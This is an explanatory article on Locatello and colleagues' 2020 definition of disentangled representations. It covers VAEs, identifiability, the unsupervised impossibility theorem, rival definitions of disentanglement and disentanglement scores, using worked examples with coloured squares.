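# Locatello et al.'s definition of disentangled representations and its use with weak supervision

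## Factors of variation, learned representations and weak supervision

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a trained model computes from an observation, such as an image, so that later programs can use those numbers instead of raw pixels. Researchers call a representation disentangled when separate numbers in it correspond to separate properties of what the image shows. The term has had several meanings, and *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) gives one definition precise enough to support a proof. The paper combines this definition with an inexpensive kind of training data, consisting of pairs of images that differ in a few respects, with no record of what differs.

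A simple example is a collection of computer-drawn images, each showing one coloured square on a black background. Three numbers, called factors of variation, determine each image: the square's size (z_1), its hue (z_2) and its position along a horizontal line (z_3). In general there are d factors, and here d = 3. The drawing program is the generator, g*, which turns a list of factor values z into an observation x = g*(z). An image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels contains 12,288 numbers, but the collection has only three degrees of freedom.

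A learned mapping r goes in the other direction, from an image x to a short vector r(x). This vector is the representation, and its entries are its coordinates. Chaining the two mappings gives the composite map c(z) = r(g*(z)), which takes the true size, hue and position to the learned coordinates. Disentanglement is a property of this composite map. For example, we can change only the hue in the drawing program and see which coordinates change.

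Locatello and colleagues call r disentangled when each factor corresponds to exactly one coordinate or group of coordinates of r(x), and vice versa, and the groups do not overlap. This is a paraphrase, and the exact wording allows more than one formal reading. If one coordinate varies with both size and hue, the representation is entangled. Allowing groups is useful for factors such as hue. If hue runs all the way round the colour wheel and back to red, a single continuous number cannot record it without a jump somewhere, but two numbers can, just as they can locate a point on a circle.

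Checking whether a representation meets the definition requires knowing the true factors, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs. Most experiments in this field therefore use artificial data sets, in which researchers set the factors themselves, or pictures of a robot arm whose joint angles they control.

Such a representation is appealing partly because a person can read it, with one number for size and another for hue. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, gave the example of a simulator that draws a small green apple and can as easily draw a small red one or a big green one. A simple classifier that uses the shape coordinate should then work equally well on all of them, including combinations absent from its training data, and the same coordinates could serve many tasks. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated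 Data*, stressed control, arguing that a good model of people should be able to vary foot length while holding height fixed, even though the two are correlated in nearly every data set.

Researchers hoped for these benefits before they had evidence of them. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets and could not confirm that more disentangled representations make it possible to learn a later task from fewer examples.

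### What the Jacobian records

The Jacobian matrix is the standard mathematical way to express how the coordinates change when one factor moves. For a map from d factors to d coordinates, it is a d-by-d table of partial derivatives. The entry in row j and column i is ∂c_j/∂z_i, the rate at which coordinate j changes when factor i changes slightly and the other factors stay fixed. The nonzero entries in a column therefore show which coordinates one factor affects, and those in a row show which factors affect one coordinate.

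Suppose training has produced c(z) = (size + hue, size − hue, position). Its Jacobian is the same at every point:

| | size | hue | position |
|---|---|---|---|
| first coordinate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second coordinate | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| third coordinate | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This representation loses no information about the factors. For example, half the sum of the first two coordinates gives the size. But it is entangled, because changing only the hue changes two coordinates, and both also depend on size. Position is separate from the other two factors, so the table splits into a two-by-two block and a single entry. This coarser separation is called block recovery.

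Suppose instead that c(z) = (log size, −2 × hue, 5 × position). The diagonal entries of the Jacobian are 1/size, −2 and 5, and every other entry is zero. Because the off-diagonal entries are zero at every value of z, each coordinate depends on only one factor. Because the diagonal entries are non-zero, each coordinate is an invertible function of its factor. The representation is therefore a coordinate-wise reparameterisation that puts each true factor on a new scale. The order of the coordinates does not matter, which is why Träuble and colleagues define a disentangled representation as one whose Jacobian is diagonal up to a permutation.

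The derivatives required to be zero must be zero everywhere. For example, a coordinate equal to size + hue² has zero derivative with respect to hue where hue is 0, but mixes the two factors at every other point.

### Variational autoencoders and the β weight

Most work on disentanglement learns r by training a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. For each learned coordinate j, the encoder computes a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j from the image x, so it maps each image to a Gaussian distribution instead of a point. The decoder takes a random draw ẑ from that distribution, with coordinates ẑ_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j where ε_j is standard Gaussian noise, and computes a probability distribution over images. (The hat distinguishes learned coordinates from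 the true factors z.) After training, researchers usually take the vector of means as r(x). The encoder that Locatello and colleagues used for their pairs had ten coordinates, so it output twenty numbers per image.

Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the data set:

L(x) = E_q[ log p_θ(x | ẑ) ] − β · KL( q_φ(ẑ | x) ‖ p(ẑ) )

Here φ and θ are the weights of the encoder and the decoder, q_φ(ẑ | x) is the Gaussian distribution the encoder produces for image x, and E_q is the average over ẑ drawn from that distribution. The decoder assigns the original image the probability p_θ(x | ẑ) given ẑ. The prior p(ẑ) is a fixed Gaussian with independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The researcher chooses the positive number β.

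The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from ẑ. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second. It is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For a Gaussian encoder and this prior, Kingma and Welling give a closed formula for the divergence, the sum of ½(μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²) over the coordinates j.

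The KL term penalizes a representation for distinguishing between images. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term, but it also carries no information about the image, because its distribution is always the same. A coordinate that gives some image μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8 nats for that image (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

When β = 1, the objective is the same as the original VAE's, and L(x) is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives to x. Higgins and colleagues proposed β-VAE, which sets β above 1. The heavier penalty limits how much information the code can carry about the image, which makes reconstructions somewhat worse. They expected the most compact code to keep independent factors separate.

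In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained models on a toy data set of images of a blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread the two factors over four coordinates, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. They also trained a simplified model on dSprites, a set of white shapes on black, and gradually raised the permitted KL from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below about 5 nats, the reconstructions captured only the shape's position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Misplacing a shape gets many pixels wrong, so position is the most useful factor to encode when capacity is small. Because this model received the true factors as input, the result is evidence about the order in which a model encodes factors that are already separated, but does not establish that an encoder starting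 from pixels would separate them.

Burgess and colleagues hypothesized that this further step happens because the encoder's noise is independent from one coordinate to the next, so the model can store position more precisely than size only by giving them different coordinates. This plausibly pushes the model to separate the two, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The KL term does encourage the learned coordinates to be independent. Pooling the Gaussians of all the images gives the aggregate posterior, the distribution of the learned coordinates over the whole data set. As *A Sober Look* explains, the average KL term is the sum of the information that ẑ carries about x and the divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior. A large β penalizes both heavily, and the divergence is smallest when the pooled coordinates are independent. But Higgins and colleagues themselves pointed out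 that independent coordinates need not be the right ones.

### Identifiability

The problem of identifiability is whether data can single out the right coordinates. A model here is a generator together with a distribution over factors. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, give the general definition, under which a class of models is identifiable if any two members that produce the same distribution of observations are equivalent, up to ambiguities listed in advance. If the true model belongs to such a class, any member that fits unlimited data perfectly has recovered the true factors, up to those ambiguities. Without identifiability, a model that fits perfectly may still have the wrong factors, and more data of the same kind will not help.

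It holds most clearly in linear independent component analysis (ICA). In the textbook cocktail party example, two people talk at once, two microphones each record a different weighted sum of their voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices. The recordings are x = As, where s holds the unknown voices and A is an unknown invertible matrix of weights. ICA looks for an unmixing matrix B that makes the entries of Bx statistically independent.

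This succeeds under two assumptions, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) review in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*: the sources are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. The second assumption matters because, once the recordings are transformed to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, a rotation still has to be identified. If both sources are uniformly distributed, a scatter plot of them fills a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards zero. The coordinates are then no longer independent, so the rotation can be detected from the data. Two Gaussian sources make a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Even when both assumptions hold, ICA cannot determine the order, scale or sign of the sources,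 but these ambiguities are harmless because the sources are still separated.

The VAE prior is such a round cloud, so by itself it does not distinguish one set of axes from a rotated set. Images are also harder to model because their pixels are not weighted sums of size, hue and position. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) calls the linear model unrealistic for collections of photographs such as ImageNet. For the nonlinear case, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that a flexible enough function can always turn the observations into independent components, and can do so in infinitely many ways that still mix the true sources. Independence can therefore identify the sources when the mixing is a matrix, but is not enough when the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

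Locatello and colleagues extended this negative result to disentangled representations, proving that unlabelled images are not enough to learn them without assumptions about both the model and the data. One response is to restrict the generator, for instance by requiring different factors to change the observation in perpendicular directions, as Gresele and colleagues explored. The other response is to collect observations that carry more information.

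### From no labels to full labels

With no supervision, the learner has only images of squares. With full supervision, every image comes with its factor values, such as size 0.4, hue 0.7 and position 0.1, and learning r becomes an ordinary prediction problem. But somebody has to supply those values and know beforehand which factors matter.

Weak supervision lies between full supervision and none. It provides information about how observations are related, but not the values of the factors. In the running example, it might be a set of image pairs in which the second square differs from the first in only one or two of size, hue and position, with no record of which. Locatello and colleagues had in mind a camera pointed at a robot arm. Between two frames taken a moment apart, some joint angles change and others do not, so the video supplies pairs without anyone labelling them. They require the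 two observations in a pair to differ, but not in every factor.

A pair of images can provide information that single images do not. If two images show squares that differ only in hue, both coordinates of the entangled map above (size + hue and size − hue) change between them, but only one coordinate of the disentangled map does. A learning method that assumes few factors differ within a pair can therefore favor the disentangled map, even without being given any hue values.

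Training on pairs of images does not label the learned coordinates. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* observes that disentanglement does not take into account the vocabulary people use to describe images. Even if a coordinate tracks hue perfectly, someone still has to vary it, look at the decoded images and recognise that the colour is changing.

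## What the definition says and how it was reached, 2013 to 2020

Researchers worked on disentangling for years before anyone defined what would count as success. *Representation Learning*, a survey by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012, usually cited in its 2013 journal version), listed general assumptions about the world that might help a machine learn. One is that several underlying factors generate the data, and that what a machine learns about one factor mostly carries over to many settings of the others. The objective was to "recover or at least disentangle" these factors, so disentangling meant less than full recovery.

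*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) is more specific. In it, a representation disentangles the factors if a simple transformation, such as a linear one, gives the value of a factor, ideally using only a few of the representation's elements. This standard concerns how easily a later program can recover a factor. The map (size + hue, size − hue) from the running example meets it fairly well, since a linear calculation recovers each factor, although the calculation needs both coordinates.

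By 2019 the usual wording started from the factors instead. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the conference paper that came before *A Sober Look*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) wrote that no single formal notion of disentanglement was yet widely accepted. They thought most researchers shared the intuition that a change in one underlying factor should change one factor in the learned representation, and they added that the idea extends to groups of factors. They did give an exact condition for complete entanglement, which holds between two sets of variables when every entry in the Jacobian of the map between them is nonzero almost everywhere, so that a change in any one variable changes all the others.

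The 2019 intuition requires only that changing one factor changes one coordinate, so it allows several factors to share a coordinate. Suppose an encoder computes (size + hue, position). Changing any one of these three factors changes just one coordinate, so the encoder satisfies the intuition, but we can't recover the size from this representation.

### The wording of 2020

Section 3 of the 2020 paper closes this gap. Locatello and colleagues first describe the goal as a mapping in which the effects of different factors are "axis-aligned with different coordinates". They then specify that each factor z_i "is associated with exactly one coordinate (or group of coordinates)" of r(x), "and vice-versa", and add in parentheses that the groups must not overlap. As a consequence, they write, varying one factor while the others stay fixed varies exactly one coordinate or group.

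"Vice-versa" rules out (size + hue, position), because its first coordinate is associated with two factors. Allowing groups of coordinates admits a representation that stores hue as two numbers. The groups can't overlap, because otherwise (size + hue, size − hue) could count as disentangled, with both coordinates assigned to size and both also assigned to hue.

The definition is stated in words, and "associated with" has no fixed mathematical meaning. The paper's full mathematical statement comes in the conclusion of its theorem, which covers the version with a single coordinate per factor. There, the learned coordinates are a coordinate-wise reparameterisation of the true factors, up to order. The paper has no separate formula for the version in which a group of coordinates describes one factor. A block-diagonal Jacobian appears partway through the proof, but it shows block recovery, where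 each block still mixes several factors.

### The definition as a formula

Suppose there are d factors and m coordinates. A natural way to formalise the sentence is to require non-empty sets G_1, …, G_d of coordinate indices, with no index in more than one set, and functions φ_1, …, φ_d such that

c(z)_{G_i} = φ_i(z_i) for every factor i and every z.

The left side means the coordinates of c(z) whose indices are in G_i. The equation makes them depend only on z_i. If every coordinate belongs to one of the sets, each factor can affect only its own group. When every G_i has a single member, the equation gives the single-coordinate version.

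The sets and functions are an interpretation of the sentence, though a fairly safe one. Requiring each φ_i to be invertible, meaning that different values of a factor always give different values in its group, needs more argument. Without this condition, φ_1 could round every size to "small" or "large", or even be constant, and the equation would still hold. Section 3 does not explicitly rule out such losses, but there are good reasons to do so. In their introduction, Locatello and colleagues describe the goal as a vector containing all the information about each factor, and their theorem considers only invertible generators and invertible candidate models. Invertibility also follows directly if their "as a result" sentence is read strictly, to mean that any variation in a factor must show up in its group. With this condition, anyone who knows the functions φ_i can recover z from c(z) by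 inverting them one group at a time.

The Jacobian entry ∂c_j/∂z_i must be zero everywhere unless j is in G_i. Once the coordinates are reordered, the single-coordinate version gives the diagonal matrix already described, and the group version gives a block-diagonal matrix. In the block-diagonal matrix, a factor with two coordinates has a block two rows high and one column wide, so the matrix need not be square. If a factor is itself a vector, which the paper allows, its block is wider.

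The derivative form is slightly narrower than the equation because there is no derivative with respect to a discrete factor, such as whether a shape is a square or a heart. The equation covers discrete factors as written.

### Small cases

Write s for size and h for hue. The table gives the verdict on five composite maps, with invertibility included.

| c(s, h) | Rows of the Jacobian | Disentangled, one coordinate per factor | Disentangled, one group per factor |
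|---|---|---|---|
| (s, h) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | yes | yes |
| (s³, −h) | (3s², 0), (0, −1) | yes | yes |
| (s + h, s − h) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | no | no |
| (s, s + h) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | no | no |
| (s, sin h, cos h) | (1, 0), (0, cos h), (0, −sin h) | no | yes |

The map (s³, −h) stretches one axis and flips the other, which the definition permits. A nonzero derivative is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary: the derivative of s³ is 3s², which is zero at s = 0, yet no two numbers have the same cube. Size is always positive, so its derivative 3s² is never zero. For a factor that passes through zero, such as position measured from the centre of the image, the cube would satisfy the definition but not the conditions of the paper's theorem, which also requires the inverse functions to be smooth.

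With the map (s, s + h), changing the size moves both coordinates, so enlarging the square while keeping its colour requires changing both numbers by the same amount. A careless test could miss this, because changing the hue alters only the second coordinate and the first coordinate depends only on size. A test therefore has to check every factor against every coordinate.

In the last row, hue is an angle. Neither sin h nor cos h determines it alone, since 30 and 150 degrees, for example, have the same sine, but together they do. Under the single-coordinate version, this representation is not disentangled because changing hue changes two coordinates. It is disentangled under the group version, which seems clearly better for a circular factor like hue.

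The "vice-versa" in the definition causes a problem when some coordinates are unused. With ten coordinates and three factors, for example, up to seven may be left over. If one of these is constant, no factor corresponds to it, so the representation is entangled on a strict reading, which can hardly be the intention. In the group version, we can add the constant to any group, because it is trivially a function of any one factor and (s, 0) is still an invertible function of s. In the single-coordinate version, we have to exempt coordinates that don't vary with any factor. The problem doesn't arise in the theorem, where the learned model has exactly as many coordinates as there are factors.

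Locatello and colleagues treat noise in the image as another factor that goes into the generator, so a leftover coordinate that tracks this noise does correspond to a factor.

### What the definition leaves open

The definition does not fix the order, sign or scale of the coordinates, and the scale can vary widely within one coordinate. An invertible φ_i could map nine tenths of all sizes to a tiny interval and the rest to a wide one, so distances within a disentangled representation need not be meaningful.

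The definition allows any invertible mixing within a group. If position in the plane counts as one factor with two components x and y, its group may hold x + y and x − y. If the whole scene counts as one factor, with the vector (size, hue, position) as its value and the whole representation as its group, then every invertible encoder is disentangled, including one that mixes all three properties together. The definition sets no limit on how coarse the factors may be, so it can rule out an invertible encoder only once somebody has fixed a list of factors.

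Whether an encoder is disentangled depends on which factors are listed, even when the number of factors stays the same. A programmer could generate the same pictures of rectangles from width and height or from area and aspect ratio. An encoder that outputs log width and log height is disentangled with respect to width and height but entangled with respect to area and aspect ratio, because log area is the sum of the two outputs and log aspect ratio is their difference. Strictly, then, "disentangled" is always short for "disentangled with respect to these factors", and in most experiments the makers of the data set chose the factors.

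### Statistical independence is a separate assumption

In their data-generating model, Locatello and colleagues draw each factor independently, so p(z) is the product of the separate distributions p(z_i). This independence is not part of the definition, which concerns the function c. That function does not depend on how often each combination of factors occurs. If large red squares become more common in the collection, p(z) changes but c stays the same.

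A representation of people with one coordinate for height and one for foot length is disentangled, however strongly the two are correlated. A representation can also be entangled even though its coordinates are independent. For example, if the factors s and h are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, then the coordinates s + h and s − h are also independent, but each mixes both factors.

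*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) describes a commonly used statistical definition, under which a representation is disentangled if the data distribution can be modelled as a nonlinear transformation of a product of independent distributions. Under that definition, the Gaussian version of (s + h, s − h) is as disentangled as (s, h). Locatello et al.'s 2020 definition distinguishes the two, which is a strong reason to prefer it when the aim is to control one property of an image at a time.

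The definition requires that the factors be able to vary separately in the generator, even if they don't in the data. Suppose every image in a collection has s = h. Then (s + h)/2 equals s on every image, so an entangled coordinate that encodes (s + h)/2 gives the same outputs as a disentangled one that encodes s. The two differ only on combinations of s and h that the collection lacks, so the definition has to be applied to those combinations.

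### Symmetry instead of factors

A formal definition already existed when Locatello and colleagues wrote in 2019 that none was widely accepted. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, wanted to replace the vague idea of generative factors with transformations of the world. In their example, a single object on a grid can step up, down, left or right and can change colour in steps around a circle of hues. If it leaves one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. Moves and colour changes can be combined and undone, so they form a group in the mathematical sense (not a group of coordinates). This group is a product of three subgroups, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

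Let f be the map from states of this world to the representation, which corresponds to c. Higgins and colleagues require three things of it:

- Every transformation g of the world has a matching transformation of the representation.
- Transforming the world and then encoding gives the same result as encoding and then transforming: f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every state w. A map with this property is called equivariant.
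- The representation splits into subspaces, each of which is affected by one subgroup and left unchanged by all the others.

The symmetry-based definition does not require the subspaces to line up with the coordinate axes, which is where it differs most from the 2020 definition. In the earlier example (s + h, s − h), with s and h both running along a line, increasing s moves the representation along the direction (1, 1), and increasing h moves it along (1, −1). Each change affects its own separate subspace, so the map is disentangled under the symmetry-based definition. So is (s, s + h), with the directions (1, 1) and (0, 1). Locatello and colleagues would reject both. Which definition is more useful depends on the purpose. A linear classifier trained on the representation can easily undo a rotation, but a person who wants to change one property by adjusting one coordinate cannot.

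The symmetry-based definition is stricter than the 2020 definition for rotations in three dimensions. Turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. The group of rotations is therefore not a product of three one-axis subgroups, and Higgins and colleagues conclude that a single subspace must represent rotations about all three axes. An encoder that outputs three rotation angles can still count as disentangled under the 2020 definition if a researcher names those angles as the factors and restricts them to ranges in which the image determines each one.

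The symmetry-based view also gives a principled reason for storing hue as a pair of numbers. When Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE variant on images of the grid world, it learned roughly one coordinate each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour, but lost their circular structure. Their alternative represents each of the three as a point on a circle, using six real numbers in total, so that every step in the world rotates one pair by a fixed angle. They call a representation linear disentangled when all the transformations act on it linearly. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) repeats the general definition, which still does not fix the dimension or basis of the subspaces.

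Appealing to symmetry replaces the arbitrary choice of a list of factors with a choice of subgroups, because a group may split into subgroups in several ways. A cycle of six hues, for example, is also the product of a cycle of two and a cycle of three. Higgins and colleagues give a cycle of four as their example, but that one doesn't split. They acknowledge that some splits mix colour with position, define disentanglement relative to a given split, and suggest that an agent might discover the natural split by acting in the world.

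Orthogonality-based accounts, such as the one Gresele and colleagues explored, restrict the generator, which the 2020 definition does not.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) split disentanglement into three properties. A representation is modular if each coordinate conveys information about at most one factor. It is compact if each factor is associated with only one or a few coordinates. It is explicit if a simple mapping, such as a linear one, gives the value of each factor. Eastwood and Williams independently arrived at nearly the same list in the same year, under the names disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

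In the 2020 sentence, "vice-versa" amounts to modularity. "Exactly one coordinate" amounts to compactness in its strictest form, and "or group of coordinates" relaxes it. Locatello and colleagues share the part of explicitness that requires keeping all the information, but they do not require the factors to be simple to recover. They count (s³, −h) as disentangled, although no linear function recovers s from s³. The map (s + h, s − h) is perfectly explicit, although it is entangled.

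Ridgeway and Mozer argued for defining disentanglement by modularity and explicitness, without compactness. Their main example is the orientation of an object, which the pair (sin θ, cos θ) represents better than θ itself because it places 359 degrees and 1 degree close together. They also worried that forcing a network to find the smallest possible code could trap training in poor solutions, whereas redundancy leaves many equivalent good ones. According to Higgins and colleagues, compactness was the real point of disagreement among researchers. Most of the recent methods and scores assumed one coordinate per factor, while many other approaches allowed several. The orientation example seems decisive against requiring a single coordinate. The worry about training is more speculative, since it concerns how networks learn rather than which representation they should learn.

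Ridgeway and Mozer measured modularity with mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal coordinate has high mutual information with one factor and none with the rest. This test has a weakness that is only partly apparent from their verbal definition. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that it can reject a perfect copy of a factor when the factors themselves are dependent. For example, a coordinate exactly equal to a person's height fails because it also carries information about foot length. The functional definition accepts this coordinate, because its value does not change when foot length changes and height stays fixed.

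Shu and colleagues also gave a formula close to the group version above. They showed that if a model reproduces the data distribution and disentangles a chosen set I of factors in their sense, then one invertible function links the factors in I to the latent coordinates in I, and another links the remaining factors to the remaining coordinates. This separates I from everything else, but factors within either part may still be mixed. They preferred to build their theory from two weaker properties, consistency and restrictiveness, because particular kinds of supervision can guarantee each one separately.

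### Later logical accounts

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, still found no universally agreed formal definition of disentanglement. They express modularity as a logical condition: the composite map must be a product function, which applies a separate function to each factor. For example, suppose a map of two binary factors sends (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8). It loses no information, since all four output pairs differ, but it is not a product function, because the first number in the pair changes whenever either factor changes. The paper then turns such yes-or-no conditions into numerical scores.

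The same two researchers compared the existing definitions using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how maps combine. In *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023), they concluded that two properties should define disentanglement: modularity, and the existence of a decoder that recovers the factors. (They call the second property explicitness, but don't require the decoder to be simple.) Neither is enough alone. An encoder that sends every image to the same point is modular, but no decoder can recover the factors from its output. Rotating the factors keeps them recoverable but mixes them, so the result isn't modular. They also proved that when both properties hold, the decoder can work one factor at a time, so a program that needs only the hue can safely discard the rest of the representation.

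This is nearly the reading given above, with its functions φ_i and their inverses. Their constant encoder also shows a gap in the symmetry-based definition. If every state of the world has the same representation, the matching transformations can leave that representation unchanged, and all three of Higgins and colleagues' conditions hold. Zhang and Sugiyama close the gap by requiring that different transformations of the world remain different in the representation.

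Zhang and Sugiyama's definition still differs from the 2020 wording because it assumes that the division of the representation into parts is known in advance. Suppose an encoder outputs (s, h, s, h), with the first two numbers fixed as one part and the last two as the other. Each part contains both factors, so the encoder is not modular under their definition. Locatello and colleagues do not fix the groups beforehand, so the two copies of s can form one group and the two copies of h another, and the representation counts as disentangled. Their version suits unlabelled training better, because a network may place a factor in any of its coordinates.

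Zhang and Sugiyama also proved that modularity can be checked on pairs. A map is modular exactly when, for each factor, any two settings of the world that share that factor's value agree in the corresponding part of the representation. The check requires knowing only that the two settings share the value, not what the value is.

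## Why single unlabelled images are not enough, 2018 to 2019

The proof by Locatello and colleagues that unlabelled images are not enough appears in *Challenging Common Assumptions*, as Theorem 1. Suppose there are at least two factors, that they are independent, and that each has a probability density. Then there are infinitely many functions f, from factor values to factor values, with these properties:

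- f is invertible, so f(z) contains all the information in z.
- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- f(z) is completely entangled with z: every partial derivative ∂f_i/∂z_j is nonzero almost everywhere (at all points except a set with total probability zero).

Each such f gives a second way to generate the same images. Let ẑ = f(z), and define a new generator that takes ẑ, applies the inverse of f and passes the result to g*. Because ẑ has the same distribution as z, the two generators produce the same images with the same probabilities. An encoder that outputs z is perfectly disentangled with respect to the first generator and completely entangled with respect to the second, and we cannot tell from the images alone which generator produced them.

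### Rotating two factors

The simplest case has two factors, size and hue, on scales that make them independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

ẑ_1 = (z_1 − z_2)/√2 and ẑ_2 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2.

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so (ẑ_1, ẑ_2) has the same distribution as (z_1, z_2). But raising the size by 1 raises both new variables by 0.707. A drawing program controlled by ẑ_1 and ẑ_2 would produce the same collection of squares, although turning up ẑ_1 would both enlarge the square and shift its hue.

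If the factors are uniform, a rotation alone doesn't work, because it turns the square scatter plot into a diamond. The proof avoids this problem by converting the factors to Gaussians first. It builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor value by its cumulative probability, g_i(z_i) = P(factor i ≤ z_i). The results are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply h, the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, to each result. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians.
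3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

The steps combine to give f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z)))). An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the space without changing distances from the origin. The density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on that distance, so step 3 preserves their distribution, and step 4 restores the original one. Only step 3 mixes the factors, because the other steps treat each factor separately. By the chain rule, ∂f_i/∂z_j is A_ij multiplied by two positive slopes, one from converting factor j to a Gaussian and one from converting output i back. Since A_ij is nonzero, so is the derivative.

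The proof constructs infinitely many such matrices, one for each number α between 0 and ½. For each α, v is the vector of length 1 whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all √((1 − α)/(d − 1)), and A = I − 2vvᵀ. The diagonal entries of A are 1 − 2v_i² and the off-diagonal entries are −2v_i v_j, none of which is zero. Each α gives a different f.

The table shows four points at each step of the construction for two factors uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, using the 45-degree rotation above as A.

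| Factors | As Gaussians | After rotation | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.841, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.5, 0.841) | (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| (0.841, 0.841) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.414) | (0.5, 0.92) |

Changing the first factor from 0.5 to 0.841 while holding the second at 0.5 moves both outputs from 0.5 to about 0.76. Over the whole collection, the outputs still fill the unit square evenly, so their scatter plot looks just like that of the true factors.

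### What the theorem rules out

So no method can recover the factors from single images for every possible generator, however many images it has. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of labelled examples grows.

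Locatello and colleagues described their theorem as perhaps unsurprising, given Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 result. The main novelty was that they explicitly constructed alternatives in which every factor affects every coordinate. Their theorem covers only independent factors, though they expected a similar result for dependent ones. It also requires the factors to have densities, so it does not directly cover discrete factors such as shape.

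The theorem covers all generators, including very contrived ones, so it leaves open whether disentangled representations can be learned from unlabelled images in practice. Real generators may have structure that a method can exploit. Exploiting it requires an inductive bias, an assumption that leads a learner to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Locatello and colleagues stress that the assumption has to concern both the model and the data. For example, a learner might prefer the decoder with the simplest formula, but this helps only if the true generator is simpler than the entangled alternatives. Researchers argued in 2026 that the theorem does not apply under another assumption, that factors change the image in perpendicular directions.

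### Scoring a representation

Existing VAE methods have inductive biases, and only experiments can show whether these suit common data sets. The experiments need a numerical score for disentanglement, and by 2018 researchers had proposed several. Most of these scores test only one direction of the definition, either that each coordinate responds to one factor or that each factor affects one coordinate.

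| Score | What it computes | Direction tested |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Accuracy in identifying a fixed factor from average changes in all coordinates | One factor per coordinate |
| FactorVAE | Accuracy in identifying a fixed factor from the coordinate that varies least | One factor per coordinate |
| Modularity | Concentration of each coordinate's mutual information on one factor | One factor per coordinate |
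| DCI disentanglement | Concentration of each coordinate's predictive importance on one factor | One factor per coordinate |
| DCI completeness | Concentration of each factor's prediction on one coordinate | One coordinate per factor |
| Mutual information gap (MIG) | Lead of the coordinate most informative about a factor over the runner-up | One coordinate per factor |
| SAP | Lead of the coordinate that best predicts a factor over the runner-up | One coordinate per factor |

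Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score along with β-VAE. To compute it, a researcher fixes one factor, say hue, and generates pairs of images that share a hue but otherwise differ at random. The researcher then averages the absolute difference between the two representations, coordinate by coordinate. In a disentangled representation, the average is zero for the hue coordinate. A linear classifier predicts the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

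Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found a serious flaw in this score. They trained a β-VAE on dSprites that encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignored orientation, and it still scored 100% on all four factors. When orientation was the fixed factor, none of the three useful coordinates had an average of zero, and the classifier could learn to predict orientation whenever that happened.

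Their own FactorVAE score fixes a factor in the same way, but it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the dataset and records only the index of the coordinate that then varies least. A majority vote links each index to a factor. A representation that ignores a factor now scores lower, because fixing that factor does not make any particular coordinate vary less.

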